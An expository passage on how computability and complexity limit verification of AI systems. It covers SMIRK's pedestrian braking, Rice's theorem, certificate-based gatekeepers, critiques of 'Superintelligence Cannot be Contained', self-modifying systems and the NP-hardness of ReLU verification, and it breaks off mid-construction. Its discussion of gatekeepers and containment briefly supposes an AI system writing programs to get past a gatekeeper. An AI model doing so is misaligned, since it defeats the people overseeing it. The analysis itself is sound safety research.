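# How computability, complexity and training data limit what can be verified about AI systems

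## What it means to verify an AI system

Verifying a system means establishing that it meets its requirements. Developers verify most software by testing it, but in a few demanding cases they use mathematical proof. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware and memory). Researchers checked the entire kernel mathematically against an exact statement of what it should do.

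Verification matters most when an AI system runs an *automatism*, a decision or control function that operates without a person checking each output, such as a spam filter or a car's automatic braking. Confidence in an automatism therefore has to rest on what people established beforehand, and what they can establish is limited. For some questions, no algorithm gives the correct answer for every program. For others, a method exists but takes far too long. Running software also differs from the mathematical model used in proofs about it, and a learned system's training data are always finite and often unrepresentative of the world.

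A *specification* is an exact statement of the behaviour that people require of a system. The *input domain* is the set of inputs that a claim about the system covers. A *verifier* is a procedure that takes a system and a specification and returns a verdict on whether the system meets the specification. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) reserves the term *formal verification* for procedures that use mathematics, typically logic, to check a formal description of the system. Such a proof applies to the description, so someone still has to make sure that the description matches the system.

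### A car that brakes for pedestrians

Carmakers keep most of their braking software secret. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents an open braking system, called SMIRK, and its safety case (the structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough). SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle.

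When the car's radar detects an object ahead, a short piece of code computes the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their present speed and direction. If the result is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to the pedestrian detector, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters (numbers set by training rather than by a programmer). If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training images. A few handwritten rules then reject implausible detections, such as flying pedestrians. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full power.

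The top-level requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. SMIRK can violate this by missing a pedestrian, in which case the driver may still brake, or by braking for a "ghost", which Borg and colleagues judged the driver would have no chance to counteract.

Cars on sale face physical tests too. In 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, adopted a standard, FMVSS 127, that makes automatic braking for pedestrians compulsory on new light vehicles. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them at up to 45 mph. The deadline is September 2029, though the Department of Transportation told a court in March 2026 that it was preparing a proposal to extend it by two years. A later notice in the Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards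 Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), corrected an error in the test procedure for an obstructed pedestrian crossing the road.

### What a guarantee has to state

A guarantee has four parts: the object it describes, the property, the inputs it covers and the assumptions it rests on. "The car brakes for pedestrians" cannot be verified as stated because it does not specify all four. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the traditional form of a guarantee as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that system M satisfies property P in environment E. For a learned model, Wing replaces E with D, the data, which includes the unseen data that the model will receive in use.

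The object being verified could be the detector as a mathematical function, the Python program that runs it, or the whole car. A proof about the function does not by itself establish anything about the brakes.

For a neural network, property and inputs usually come as a pair. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, state the problem as

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

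A verifier can check whether a neural network's output f(x) lies in a set Y whenever its input x lies in a set X. For example, X could contain every image that differs from one photograph of a pedestrian by at most a small amount ε in any pixel, and Y could contain the outputs that mean "pedestrian". In practice, as *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) explains, verifiers often negate the desired property and search for an input in X that satisfies the negation. If no such input exists, the property holds.

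People would like X to be "every image with a pedestrian in it", but nobody has a formula for that. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) ask what the specification of a module that tells humans from other objects could be, and suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, for instance that it keeps a minimum distance from any object. SMIRK partly avoids the difficulty because it runs in a simulator, which, unlike a real street, comes with records of exactly which pixels belong to a pedestrian figure.

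Small differences in the property being verified matter. Borg and colleagues broke their "if and only if" requirement down into numerical targets, one of which allows the detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. A detector can meet that target and still violate the original requirement. Improving on one half of the requirement can also worsen performance on the other. Within 80 metres, on 158,066 test images, the second network cut faulty detections from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Braking also doesn't guarantee that the car avoids a collision. In 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians, SMIRK always started braking at the first possible frame, but still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one of those two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which had barely slowed when it hit them.

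Readers of a guarantee most easily overlook its assumptions. SMIRK's developers restricted it to single-lane rural roads in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian, no other traffic and a top speed of 70 km/h. Its time-to-collision calculation assumes constant motion, which is false if a child stops halfway across the road. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* contrasts ordinary software, whose correctness engineers define relative to a fixed and known machine, with robots, which act in surroundings their designers know only partly at best. Wing points out that proving something about unseen data requires assumptions about those data, and that the reasoning may be circular because the same assumptions may have gone into building the model.

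### Proofs, tests and estimates

A proof covers every input in the domain, while a test covers only the inputs that someone tried. SMIRK's camera delivers images of 752 by 480 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, the number of possible images would have more than 108,000 digits. The independent test of SMIRK's detector used 208,884 images. Testing can still disprove a claim about all inputs, because a single failing input (a *counterexample*) is enough.

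A statistical estimate lies in between. Engineers draw inputs at random from some source and infer a bound on the failure rate with a confidence level, such as "below one in a thousand, with 95% confidence", where the percentage is how often the method yields a correct bound. The bound permits some failures and holds only for inputs from the same source. In the independent test, SMIRK's detector, with the second network attached, missed about 3.2% of pedestrians within 50 metres. The test images show only three human figures, filmed at ten frames a second, so many images are nearly identical and the effective sample is much smaller than the number of images.

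A proof can also be about a proportion of inputs. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) defines a property (I, O, p), which holds if at least a share p of the volume of the input region I leads to outputs in O. The proof does not rely on sampling. Volume is an odd measure of importance for camera images, though, because nearly all the volume of the space of possible images is visual noise that a camera on a street would never record.

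### Sound, complete and tractable

People judge a verifier by three properties. It is *sound* if it never approves a system that violates the specification. It is *complete* if it approves every system that meets the specification. It is *tractable* if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem (n² or n³, say, but not 2ⁿ).

Soundness, completeness and tractability are each easy to achieve alone, but hard to achieve together for useful kinds of systems. A verifier that rejects everything is sound, and one that decides by tossing a coin is tractable. One that approves everything is complete, an example Agarwal (2026) also uses in *No Certificate for Alignment*. If a system has finitely many inputs, a verifier that tests every input is both sound and complete, but with SMIRK's camera it would never finish in practice.

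Real tools sit between these extremes, and many return a third verdict, "unknown". Liu and colleagues describe methods that compute, layer by layer, a region certain to contain every output the network can produce on X. If that region lies inside Y, the property holds. If part of it sticks out, the cause may be a real bad output or merely slack in the calculation. Such a method is sound and usually much faster than an exact one, and it pays with completeness. (A warning about vocabulary: *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) equates soundness with having no false negatives, Agarwal with having no false positives. They mean the same thing. One counts an alarm as the positive result, the other an approval.)

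What can be verified about a system depends heavily on what the verifier may examine. A verifier with *white-box* access can inspect the system's code and weights, while one with *black-box* access can see only its outputs. Anyone has white-box access to SMIRK, but a test driver steering a finished car at a dummy has only black-box access.

Agarwal's paper, an unreviewed preprint by a single author, shows how easily the two are confused. It argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable when the property must hold over an open-ended input domain. Part of its argument is that a fast verifier can try only a limited number of inputs, and for any such set of inputs there is a good system and a bad system that give the same answers on all of them. A sound verifier must reject the bad system, so it also rejects the good one and is therefore incomplete.

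That is correct for a verifier with black-box access. But under the paper's definitions, the verifier has access to the system itself, including its parameters. The paper's example is a system that outputs 1 whenever the input x exceeds a threshold θ and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A white-box verifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05, which is sound, complete and takes one step. So this half of the argument limits only black-box testing, and any limit on white-box verification has to be shown another way.

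### Three questions that people run together

Verifying AI involves three different questions: whether one method can judge every system, whether anyone can judge a particular system, and whether engineers can build a system so that someone can judge it. In disputes about verification, people often use a theorem about one of these questions to draw a conclusion about another.

The best-known impossibility results rule out a single method that works for every system. A yes-or-no question is *undecidable* if no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Rice's theorem (1953) establishes that every non-trivial question about what programs compute is undecidable.

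The question of whether one fixed car meets one fixed specification cannot be undecidable in this sense. The answer is yes or no, so one of two one-line programs, "print yes" or "print no", is correct. To learn which one, people have to find a proof or a counterexample, and that may be easy, very hard or, for some contrived programs, impossible within a given set of axioms. For example, a controller that brakes at every moment never fails to brake for a pedestrian, and the proof takes one line. Even Großmann (2026), in the preprint *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, grants that worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

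Building a system to be verifiable is different from checking it afterwards. Seshia and colleagues, like Wing, call the ideal "correct by construction", meaning that the design process itself ensures that the specification holds. In SMIRK, for example, the software uses the detector only after the radar code has reported a time to collision under four seconds. If the program follows its published description, it therefore never brakes without such a report, whatever the detector's 7.5-million-parameter network outputs. This proof requires no analysis of the network, but it rules out only one kind of ghost braking and does not cover missed pedestrians.

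Limits on what an AI system can compute are also distinct from limits on what can be verified about it. If a night image is too dark to contain the information that someone is standing there, no detector can find the person, which is a limit on the detector. The limit is on the verifier when a detector gets every image right but nobody can prove it. Neither limit implies the other. For example, a controller that never brakes computes almost nothing, yet it is easy to prove that it never brakes for an obstacle that isn't there.

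### Where the limits bite

Different limits affect different parts of the braking system. Undecidability affects the software if someone wants a tool that judges arbitrary programs. The detector is a fixed network with finitely many possible input images, so exact answers about it exist in principle, but the general problem of proving them is NP-complete, which means that no fast method for all cases is known. Training is also limited by what can be computed, so an accurate detector may exist that no training algorithm can find. Rounding matters when the network runs on a chip, because computers calculate with a fixed number of digits, and a proof about real numbers may not hold for the rounded calculations.

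The braking rule can be coded correctly and still rely on a false assumption about how people move. Statistically, a finite number of road tests and test images can support only so low a failure rate. SMIRK's detector was trained on images of three adult figures in clear daylight, but the US standard requires braking in the dark, and adding more images like these would not fix the mismatch.

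## Undecidable questions about what a program will do

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program ever stops. A tool that judged arbitrary programs would have to determine this, among other things. Most impossibility results about verifying AI reuse Turing's proof.

### The halting problem

Suppose someone had a procedure D that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether the program halts on that input. A programmer could then write a program G that takes a program's code as input and uses D to check whether that program halts when given its own code. G loops forever if D reports that the program halts, and halts at once if D reports that it doesn't.

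If a program D could correctly report whether any program halts on a given input, we could write a program G that takes a program's code, uses D to check whether that program halts when run on its own code, and then does the opposite. When G runs on its own code, it loops forever if D reports that it halts, and halts if D reports that it loops. D is wrong in both cases, so no such D can exist.

It is easier to confirm that a program halts than that it runs forever. To confirm halting, people can run the program and wait. No procedure can confirm that a program runs forever in every case where it does. If one existed, people could run it alongside the program. Either the program would halt or the procedure would confirm that it never will, and that would solve the halting problem.

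### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to nearly every question about what programs do. Take a rule that a program must never perform some forbidden action, such as opening a safe. For any program M and input w, a programmer can write a program with two steps:

1. Simulate M on w, with no effect on anything outside the simulation.
2. Open the safe.

This program opens the safe if and only if M halts on w. A verifier that could determine whether any given program ever opens the safe would therefore solve the halting problem.

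The general proof has the same shape. Let P be a property of what programs compute, and suppose that a program that loops forever on every input lacks P. Pick some program q that has P. Given M and w, write a program that takes an input y, simulates M on w, and then returns whatever q returns on y. If M halts, the new program behaves exactly like q and has P. If M doesn't halt, the new program never answers anything and lacks P. Deciding P would again decide halting. (If the looping program has P, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.)

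Rice's theorem has three conditions. The property must be *semantic*, which means that it depends on what a program does, not on how it is written. Having fewer than 100 lines is not a semantic property, and it is easy to check. The property must also be non-trivial, which means that some programs have it and others do not. The verifier must handle arbitrary programs in a language that can express any computation. "Brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent" is semantic and non-trivial, but a verifier for SMIRK has to handle only SMIRK, so it does not meet the third condition. The theorem also does not rule out a verifier that sometimes returns "unknown".

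### What evidence can confirm

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that always gives the right answer, but it may still be possible to confirm one of the two answers, yes or no. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the conditions under which this is possible. The paper is an unreviewed preprint by a single author, but its central proofs are short reductions from the halting problem that a reader can check by hand.

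Pérez-Acle describes an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper may take unlimited time, but each verdict needs a *certificate*, which is finite evidence that a simple procedure can check. Pérez-Acle considers three rules.

The first rule is never to open the safe. If a program breaks this rule, the number of steps it takes to open the safe is a certificate of the violation, which a gatekeeper or anyone else can check by running the program for that long. But a certificate that the program "simulate M on w, then open the safe" obeys the rule would also certify that M never halts on w, and no procedure can supply such a certificate in every case where M doesn't halt.

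The second rule is confidentiality. A program receives a secret bit and publishes a sequence of values, which must be the same whether the bit is 0 or 1. Here the gatekeeper can confirm neither compliance nor violations in general:

- **Compliance:** Consider a program that simulates M on w and then publishes the secret. It complies exactly if M never halts.
- **Violations:** Consider a program that publishes 0 at once if the secret is 0, but otherwise simulates M on w before publishing 0. It violates the rule exactly if M never halts, because one of its two reports then stays empty forever.

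The result about violations assumes an observer who ignores timing and so cannot tell a run that never produces output from one that is slow to produce it. An observer with a clock would count the delay as a leak and could confirm it.

The third rule is that the program must eventually answer every input. Again, neither side is confirmable:

- **Compliance:** On input n, a program simulates M on w for n steps. It loops forever if M has halted by then and otherwise returns 0. It answers every input exactly if M never halts.
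- **Violations:** Another program ignores its input, simulates M on w, and answers once M halts. It breaks the rule exactly if M never halts.

Pérez-Acle then proves a general criterion for rules about visible behaviour. Evidence can confirm that a program belongs to a category exactly when every program in the category produces some finite record of events that guarantees it belongs, whatever it does afterwards, and an algorithm can list those records. "Calls the audit function on input 0" meets the criterion, but "never calls the audit function" and "eventually calls the audit function on every input" do not.

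Every sound set of rules for approving programs also misses a safe program that a programmer can write down. The program searches for a certificate, under those rules, that it will never open the safe, and opens the safe only if it finds one. If a certificate existed, the program would find it and open the safe, so sound rules cannot certify it. The search therefore never ends, and the program is safe. It is only slightly longer than the procedure that checks the certificates. Pérez-Acle built one such program for each of four simple certifiers, and none certified its program.

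This doesn't make any particular program impossible to prove safe. Anyone who knows that the rules are sound can prove the omitted program safe and add it to the rules, but the longer set of rules will omit a different program.

### What a time limit changes

Real requirements come with deadlines, since a car must brake in time to avoid a pedestrian. A deadline makes it decidable whether a program meets the requirement. For example, a checker can find out whether a program opens a safe within T steps by running it for T steps.

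The checker cannot always do much better than that. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that runs the checker on its own code, with limit T, then opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if it is "forbidden". The verdict is therefore wrong whenever the checker finishes early enough for the program to act within T steps. A checker that is right about every program must spend roughly T steps on this one, up to a constant factor on machines that simulate one another efficiently. The program is short, since its length grows only with the number of digits in T.

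Pérez-Acle ran the construction against eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program for the whole limit was right every time. The other seven were always wrong, including one that simulated the program for half the limit, one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction and one that chose its answer by coin toss.

The same reasoning applies to real computers because their memory is finite. A program with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states. If it has not opened the safe after 2ᵐ steps, it has repeated a state and will never open the safe. The question is therefore decidable for every physical computer, but an always-correct checker may need on the order of 2ᵐ steps. With one kilobyte of memory, the number of states has 2,467 digits. A checker that may return "unknown" is not subject to this bound and can be fast.

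### One hard program and 2.2 million random ones

The programs so far refer to halting or to their own checker, which may make them look artificial. Pérez-Acle also gives an ordinary-looking one. It goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, checks whether each is the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted since the eighteenth century. They know of no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. The program passed a test of a million steps, which covered every even number up to 2,000,004. A control program, built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, failed the same kind of test at step 1,001.

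The safety of a single program is not undecidable, but for this program it is an open question. Pérez-Acle writes that no rulebook can certify the program as safe unless someone proves the conjecture. Strictly, a rulebook that listed the program as safe would be sound if the conjecture is true, but nobody could currently know that it was sound.

Pérez-Acle generated 200,000 random programs at each of eleven lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions, to find out how often such difficulties arise in programs not designed to cause them. About 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 8 steps caught every unsafe program with 4 instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24. At 32 steps, it missed 0.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions. At 64 steps, it missed two programs in total, and at 128 or more it missed none.

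Running the test for longer did not eliminate its errors about confidentiality. From 64 steps onwards, it wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. The programs it still wrongly rejected after 1,024 steps all publish the same endless sequence in both runs, but at different speeds, so at any moment one report is ahead of the other.

Pérez-Acle concludes that undecidability is an obstacle for adversarial programs rather than typical ones. The experiment gives only modest support for extending this to real software. Random instructions rarely carry out a long computation, whereas people write programs to do just that. An AI system trying to get past a gatekeeper would not write random programs either. The error counts also leave out programs whose true status Pérez-Acle's methods could not settle, and undecidability would show up among those.

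### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

The best-known use of these results in AI safety is the claim of Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. A superintelligence here is a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the brightest humans. The journal article's argument runs as follows:

1. To contain a machine is to stop it from acting whenever its program R, given the state of the world D as input, will harm humans, and to let it act otherwise.
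2. Containment therefore needs a function Harm(R, D) that always correctly reports whether R will do harm on input D.
3. No algorithm computes this function for all programs and inputs. Take a program that runs T on input I and then harms humans. It does harm exactly if T halts on I, so Harm would solve the halting problem.
4. A superintelligence must be able to simulate any program on any input, and its language must contain an operation that harms humans.
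5. So no algorithm can contain a superintelligence.

The third step is correct and repeats the construction with the safe. The first step sets a very high standard, because it requires containment to block everything harmful and nothing else. A box that never lets the machine act would fail this definition, although it would protect people completely. Alfonseca and colleagues consider total isolation but object that it would give up the machine's benefits.

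*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, addresses the fourth step. It points out that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that judges every program, while engineers want to judge particular ones. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

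This reply is right about Rice's theorem, but the fourth step is meant to avoid that objection. If one fixed machine will run whatever program arrives in its input, questions about that machine on different inputs are as hard as questions about all programs. CSER responds in its second point that engineers need not build an AI that executes arbitrary subroutines, and that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary either.

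The fourth step has another gap, because a machine that can simulate any program need not carry out the simulated program's actions in the world. An interpreter with no connection to the outside can simulate the harmful program without hurting anyone. The argument works only if the machine performs the harmful operation when the simulated program calls for it, and engineers can leave out the connection between the simulated call and the real operation or put a check on it.

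Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling. They consider it useless for superintelligence, because a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change would need powerful sensors and an unrestricted programming language. Computability theory neither supports nor refutes this claim about which machines will be useful. They also suggest that people could accept a small error rate. This has to mean errors on a small share of programs, because Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that makes random choices cannot be right with probability at least two thirds on every program. If it could, an algorithm could work out the right answer by adding up the probabilities.

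The article's example of a hard problem, the busy beaver, supports CSER's position as much as the article's. A *busy beaver* is the machine that, among all halting machines with n internal states, writes the most symbols on a blank tape. The general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can identify busy beavers for every n, but individual cases can be solved. When the article appeared, researchers had not resolved about 40 of the five-state machines. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

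In its response, CSER accepts that complex programs can have unintended consequences and calls this a great potential source of risk. It does not claim that advanced AI will be easy to predict.

### Systems built to halt

If no method can judge arbitrary programs, developers can instead restrict which programs they build. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting from a finite set of components proven to have the desired property and combining them only through operations that preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems, all with that property.

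Their main example is an ordinary neural network, which always halts because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear operations. Suppose its input has L bits, and a function J(i, o) returns whether output o is acceptable for input i. A verifier can run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply J to each input and its output. It is therefore decidable whether the network's output is acceptable for every input, though this check is far too slow for camera images.

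Melo and colleagues suggest an easier method, which is to run J while the system is in use and replace any output J rejects with one it accepts. The guarantee then holds for any model that halts, without any analysis of the model. The difficult part is then writing J. Checking that an output lies between 0 and 1 takes one line of code, but checking that a car brakes exactly when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent would require J to recognise pedestrians, which is the task the detector was built to do.

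A program that always halts can also become part of a system that doesn't. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, discusses this problem in language models. A model that stops after a fixed number of words halts, but a programmer can turn it into an agent by running it in a loop, and the loop may run forever. The 2024 version proposes adding a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps.

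In the 2024 version, Melo and colleagues add that guaranteed halting makes the system's other non-trivial properties decidable too. This is true only if the inputs have bounded length. Pérez-Acle gives a counterexample for unbounded inputs: a program takes a number n, simulates a Turing machine M on a fixed input w for n steps, and returns 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. The program halts on every input. It always returns 0 exactly when M never halts on w, so no algorithm can decide, for every program of this kind, whether it always returns 0. With bounded inputs the claim holds, because an agent that takes at most k steps and reads L bits at each has at most 2ᵏᴸ possible input histories, and a verifier could in principle check them all.

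### Every finite system, or one?

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, another unreviewed preprint by a single author, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues that finiteness does not remove the undecidability. The reply relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no algorithm can list exactly those sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. First-order logic makes statements about objects with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them.

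The proof again uses the halting problem. For any machine M, a logician can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M: the time steps, the tape contents at each step, the rules for moving from one step to the next, and a last step at which M halts. A finite structure that makes the sentence true is a record of such a run, so one exists if and only if M halts. The negated sentence is therefore true in every finite structure if and only if M never halts. An algorithm that listed every sentence that is true in all finite structures would confirm every case of non-halting, which no algorithm can do.

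Gumbau Mezquita treats each structure as a hardware configuration and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite configurations. But a deployed system is one configuration, and Gumbau Mezquita concedes in a corollary that exhaustive search can determine whether any one fixed finite structure is safe. The paper argues that an AI system's guarantee must also cover whatever configuration the system turns itself into next.

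Software that rewrites itself on fixed hardware still has only finitely many possible versions. If the machine has m bits of memory, every version is among the 2ᵐ states of that memory. Trakhtenbrot's theorem becomes relevant only if nothing limits the size of the hardware in advance. Even then, it rules out only a single procedure that works for all sentences. Someone may still prove a particular sentence for structures of every size, as mathematicians do by induction.

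The paper's second objection is that checking even one fixed structure is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the problem's size. This is an obstacle to exhaustive search, but Gumbau Mezquita notes that it doesn't make every specification intractable.

### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita also asks whether a system that is safe now will remain safe after it rewrites itself. The paper models rewriting as a computable rule Φ, which turns a program's code x into its successor's code Φ(x). Its theorem states that, under certain conditions on Φ, no algorithm can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) have the same status, both safe or both unsafe. The main conditions are that a successor's behaviour depends only on its predecessor's behaviour, and that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe.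 The proof applies Rice's theorem, because having the same status as its successor is a non-trivial semantic property of a program.

The theorem also covers systems that are unsafe to begin with, so it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that no algorithm can take a system already known to be safe and decide whether its successor will be safe. In the paper's example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and Φ removes its answers to every input except 0, so no successor is safe. A one-line program that always answers "safety is lost" is therefore correct for every system known to be safe. The undecidable part of the example is whether the original system was safe.

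A different rewriting rule does support the conclusion. Suppose the current program answers every input with the same harmless number, which encodes a machine M and an input w. The rule Φ replaces this program with one that decodes the number, simulates M on w, and opens the safe if the simulation halts. The current program is always safe, and its successor is safe exactly when M never halts on w. No algorithm can decide this for every M and w, so none can predict whether arbitrary rewriting will keep a safe program safe.

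Gumbau Mezquita goes further and claims that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. SMIRK is a counterexample. Its developers could keep changing the car's behaviour by retraining the pedestrian detector every night, and the car would still never brake without a radar report as long as they left the radar check alone. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem does not apply when designers restrict the rewriting enough, but considers the restriction a loss of capacity for self-improvement.

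The paper's argument that supervising one AI with another leads to an endless regress has a similar problem. The argument assumes that each supervisor must also rewrite itself in ways that can destroy its reliability. A supervisor may need to be capable, but its designers don't have to let it change its own code.

Other proposals allow only some modifications. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), a preprint about the limits on checking a proposed modification against the original agent, discusses an early one, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003). A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it finds a proof that the change raises its expected utility. It therefore passes over good changes that it cannot prove to be good.

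Another preprint, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), considers a gate that makes mistakes. At step n, the gate accepts an unsafe modification with probability δₙ. The paper requires the sum of all δₙ to be finite, so that there is some chance of never accepting an unsafe modification. It also requires the probabilities of accepting good modifications to have an infinite sum, so that the system keeps improving. A constant error rate of one in a million fails the first requirement, because the sum grows without limit over an endless series of modifications. The gate therefore has to become more reliable over time without rejecting too many good modifications.

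### Gödel's theorem and Kolmogorov complexity

Writers on AI safety often cite Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 alongside Turing's result. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with mechanically checkable proofs and enough arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. A similar result about programs follows from the halting problem. Suppose such a system proved only true statements, including every true statement of the form "M never halts on w". Listing all its proofs would then confirm every case of non-halting, which is impossible. So for any such system that proves only true statements, there is a safe program that the system cannot prove safe.

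This adds a limit on proofs to the limit on algorithms. Even a mathematician with unlimited time and ingenuity cannot prove such a program safe without adopting further axioms. Gödel also showed that a system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. This creates a problem, known as the Löbian obstacle, for an agent that replaces itself only with successors whose reasoning it can prove reliable, because a successor may reason from the same axioms.

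*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses Gödel's theorem and the halting problem to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. The theorems establish only that, for any given method, an expressive language contains some programs that the method fails to predict. They don't establish whether a particular AI model is one of those programs.

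*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026), an unreviewed single-author preprint, tries to tie the limit to information content. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Here x records an input, the system's output and the policy the output should satisfy. The theorem is that, for any sound formal system and every sufficiently large n, no proof in the system establishes "x complies with the policy and K(x) > n". If such proofs existed for arbitrarily large n, a short program could search for one and print its x, so K(x) would be less than n, contradicting the proof.

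The theorem is correct, but it does not support Hasan's conclusion that no verifier can certify all compliant interactions of high complexity. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that "K(x) > n" is unprovable for large n. The combined statement "x complies and K(x) > n" is therefore unprovable under any policy, whether or not "x complies" is provable. If the policy is that a braking command must lie between 0 and 1, a verifier can easily check it, however complex the camera image in x is. If Hasan's inference were right, the recommended remedy of attaching a proof of compliance to each output would also fail, because a verifier that checks such proofs is itself a fixed verifier. Pérez-Acle establishes a similar link between size and certification without this gap, using a program that searches for its own certificate to show directly that the rules fail to certify a safe program of about their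 own length.

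## The cost of exact proofs about neural networks

A neural network with fixed weights always halts, so whether it meets an exact specification is decidable. But every known method that always gives the right answer takes exponentially long on some networks, and most computer scientists believe no such method is fast on all of them.

### A network with two units

Most work on exact verification concerns *ReLU networks*. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero.

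*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) states the verification problem for a ReLU network N with rational weights and two lists of linear inequalities. The first list, L₁, describes the input domain, and the second, L₂, describes the forbidden outputs. The problem is to decide whether some input x satisfies L₁ while the output N(x) satisfies L₂. A "yes" answer means that a counterexample exists.

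A network with two units is enough to show the difficulty. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

for inputs x between −2 and 2, and take the claim that f(x) never exceeds 1.5. A quick way to check the claim is to work out the range of each part. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between −1 and 2. This range extends beyond 1.5, so the check fails.

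The claim is nevertheless true, and splitting the domain into cases proves it. Below 0, both units output zero and f(x) = 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first unit is on and f(x) = x. Above 1, both units are on and f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The largest value is 1. (Two units have four on/off combinations, but the fourth would need x to be below 0 and above 1 at once.)

The same approach works for any ReLU network. Once a verifier fixes the on/off state of every unit, the network becomes a linear function, and linear programming (a standard method for maximising a linear function under linear inequalities) finds the largest output in polynomial time. But there can be up to 2ⁿ cases to check, where n is the number of *undecided* units, meaning those that some inputs in the domain switch on and others switch off. For 300 undecided units, checking all 2³⁰⁰ cases at a billion per second would take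 more than 10⁷³ years.

This count is an upper limit, and the actual number of cases can be much smaller. A network with one input and one layer of 300 units has at most 301 cases, because each unit switches at only one point. The network ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + … + ReLU(x₃₀₀) has all 2³⁰⁰ cases if every input can be positive or negative, but its maximum is easy to find by making each input as large as possible. A large number of cases therefore means only that checking them one by one is slow, and showing that cleverer methods are also slow takes a different argument.

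### Turning a logic formula into a network

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues stated that the verification problem for ReLU networks is *NP-complete*, in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most later papers credit Katz and colleagues with the result, but Alsmann, Sälzer and Lange describe it as a claim and attribute the proof to a 2021 paper by Sälzer and Lange.

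The problem is in NP by the case analysis above. If a counterexample exists, the on/off states that the counterexample produces serve as the certificate. A checker fixes those states and solves one linear program to confirm that a forbidden output is reachable.

The other half of the proof translates logic into networks. It starts from *3-SAT*, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins three items with "or", where an item is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some choice of true and false values makes the whole formula true. Small pieces of network, known as gadgets, imitate each part of the formula:

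- A variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. Its negation is 1 − x.
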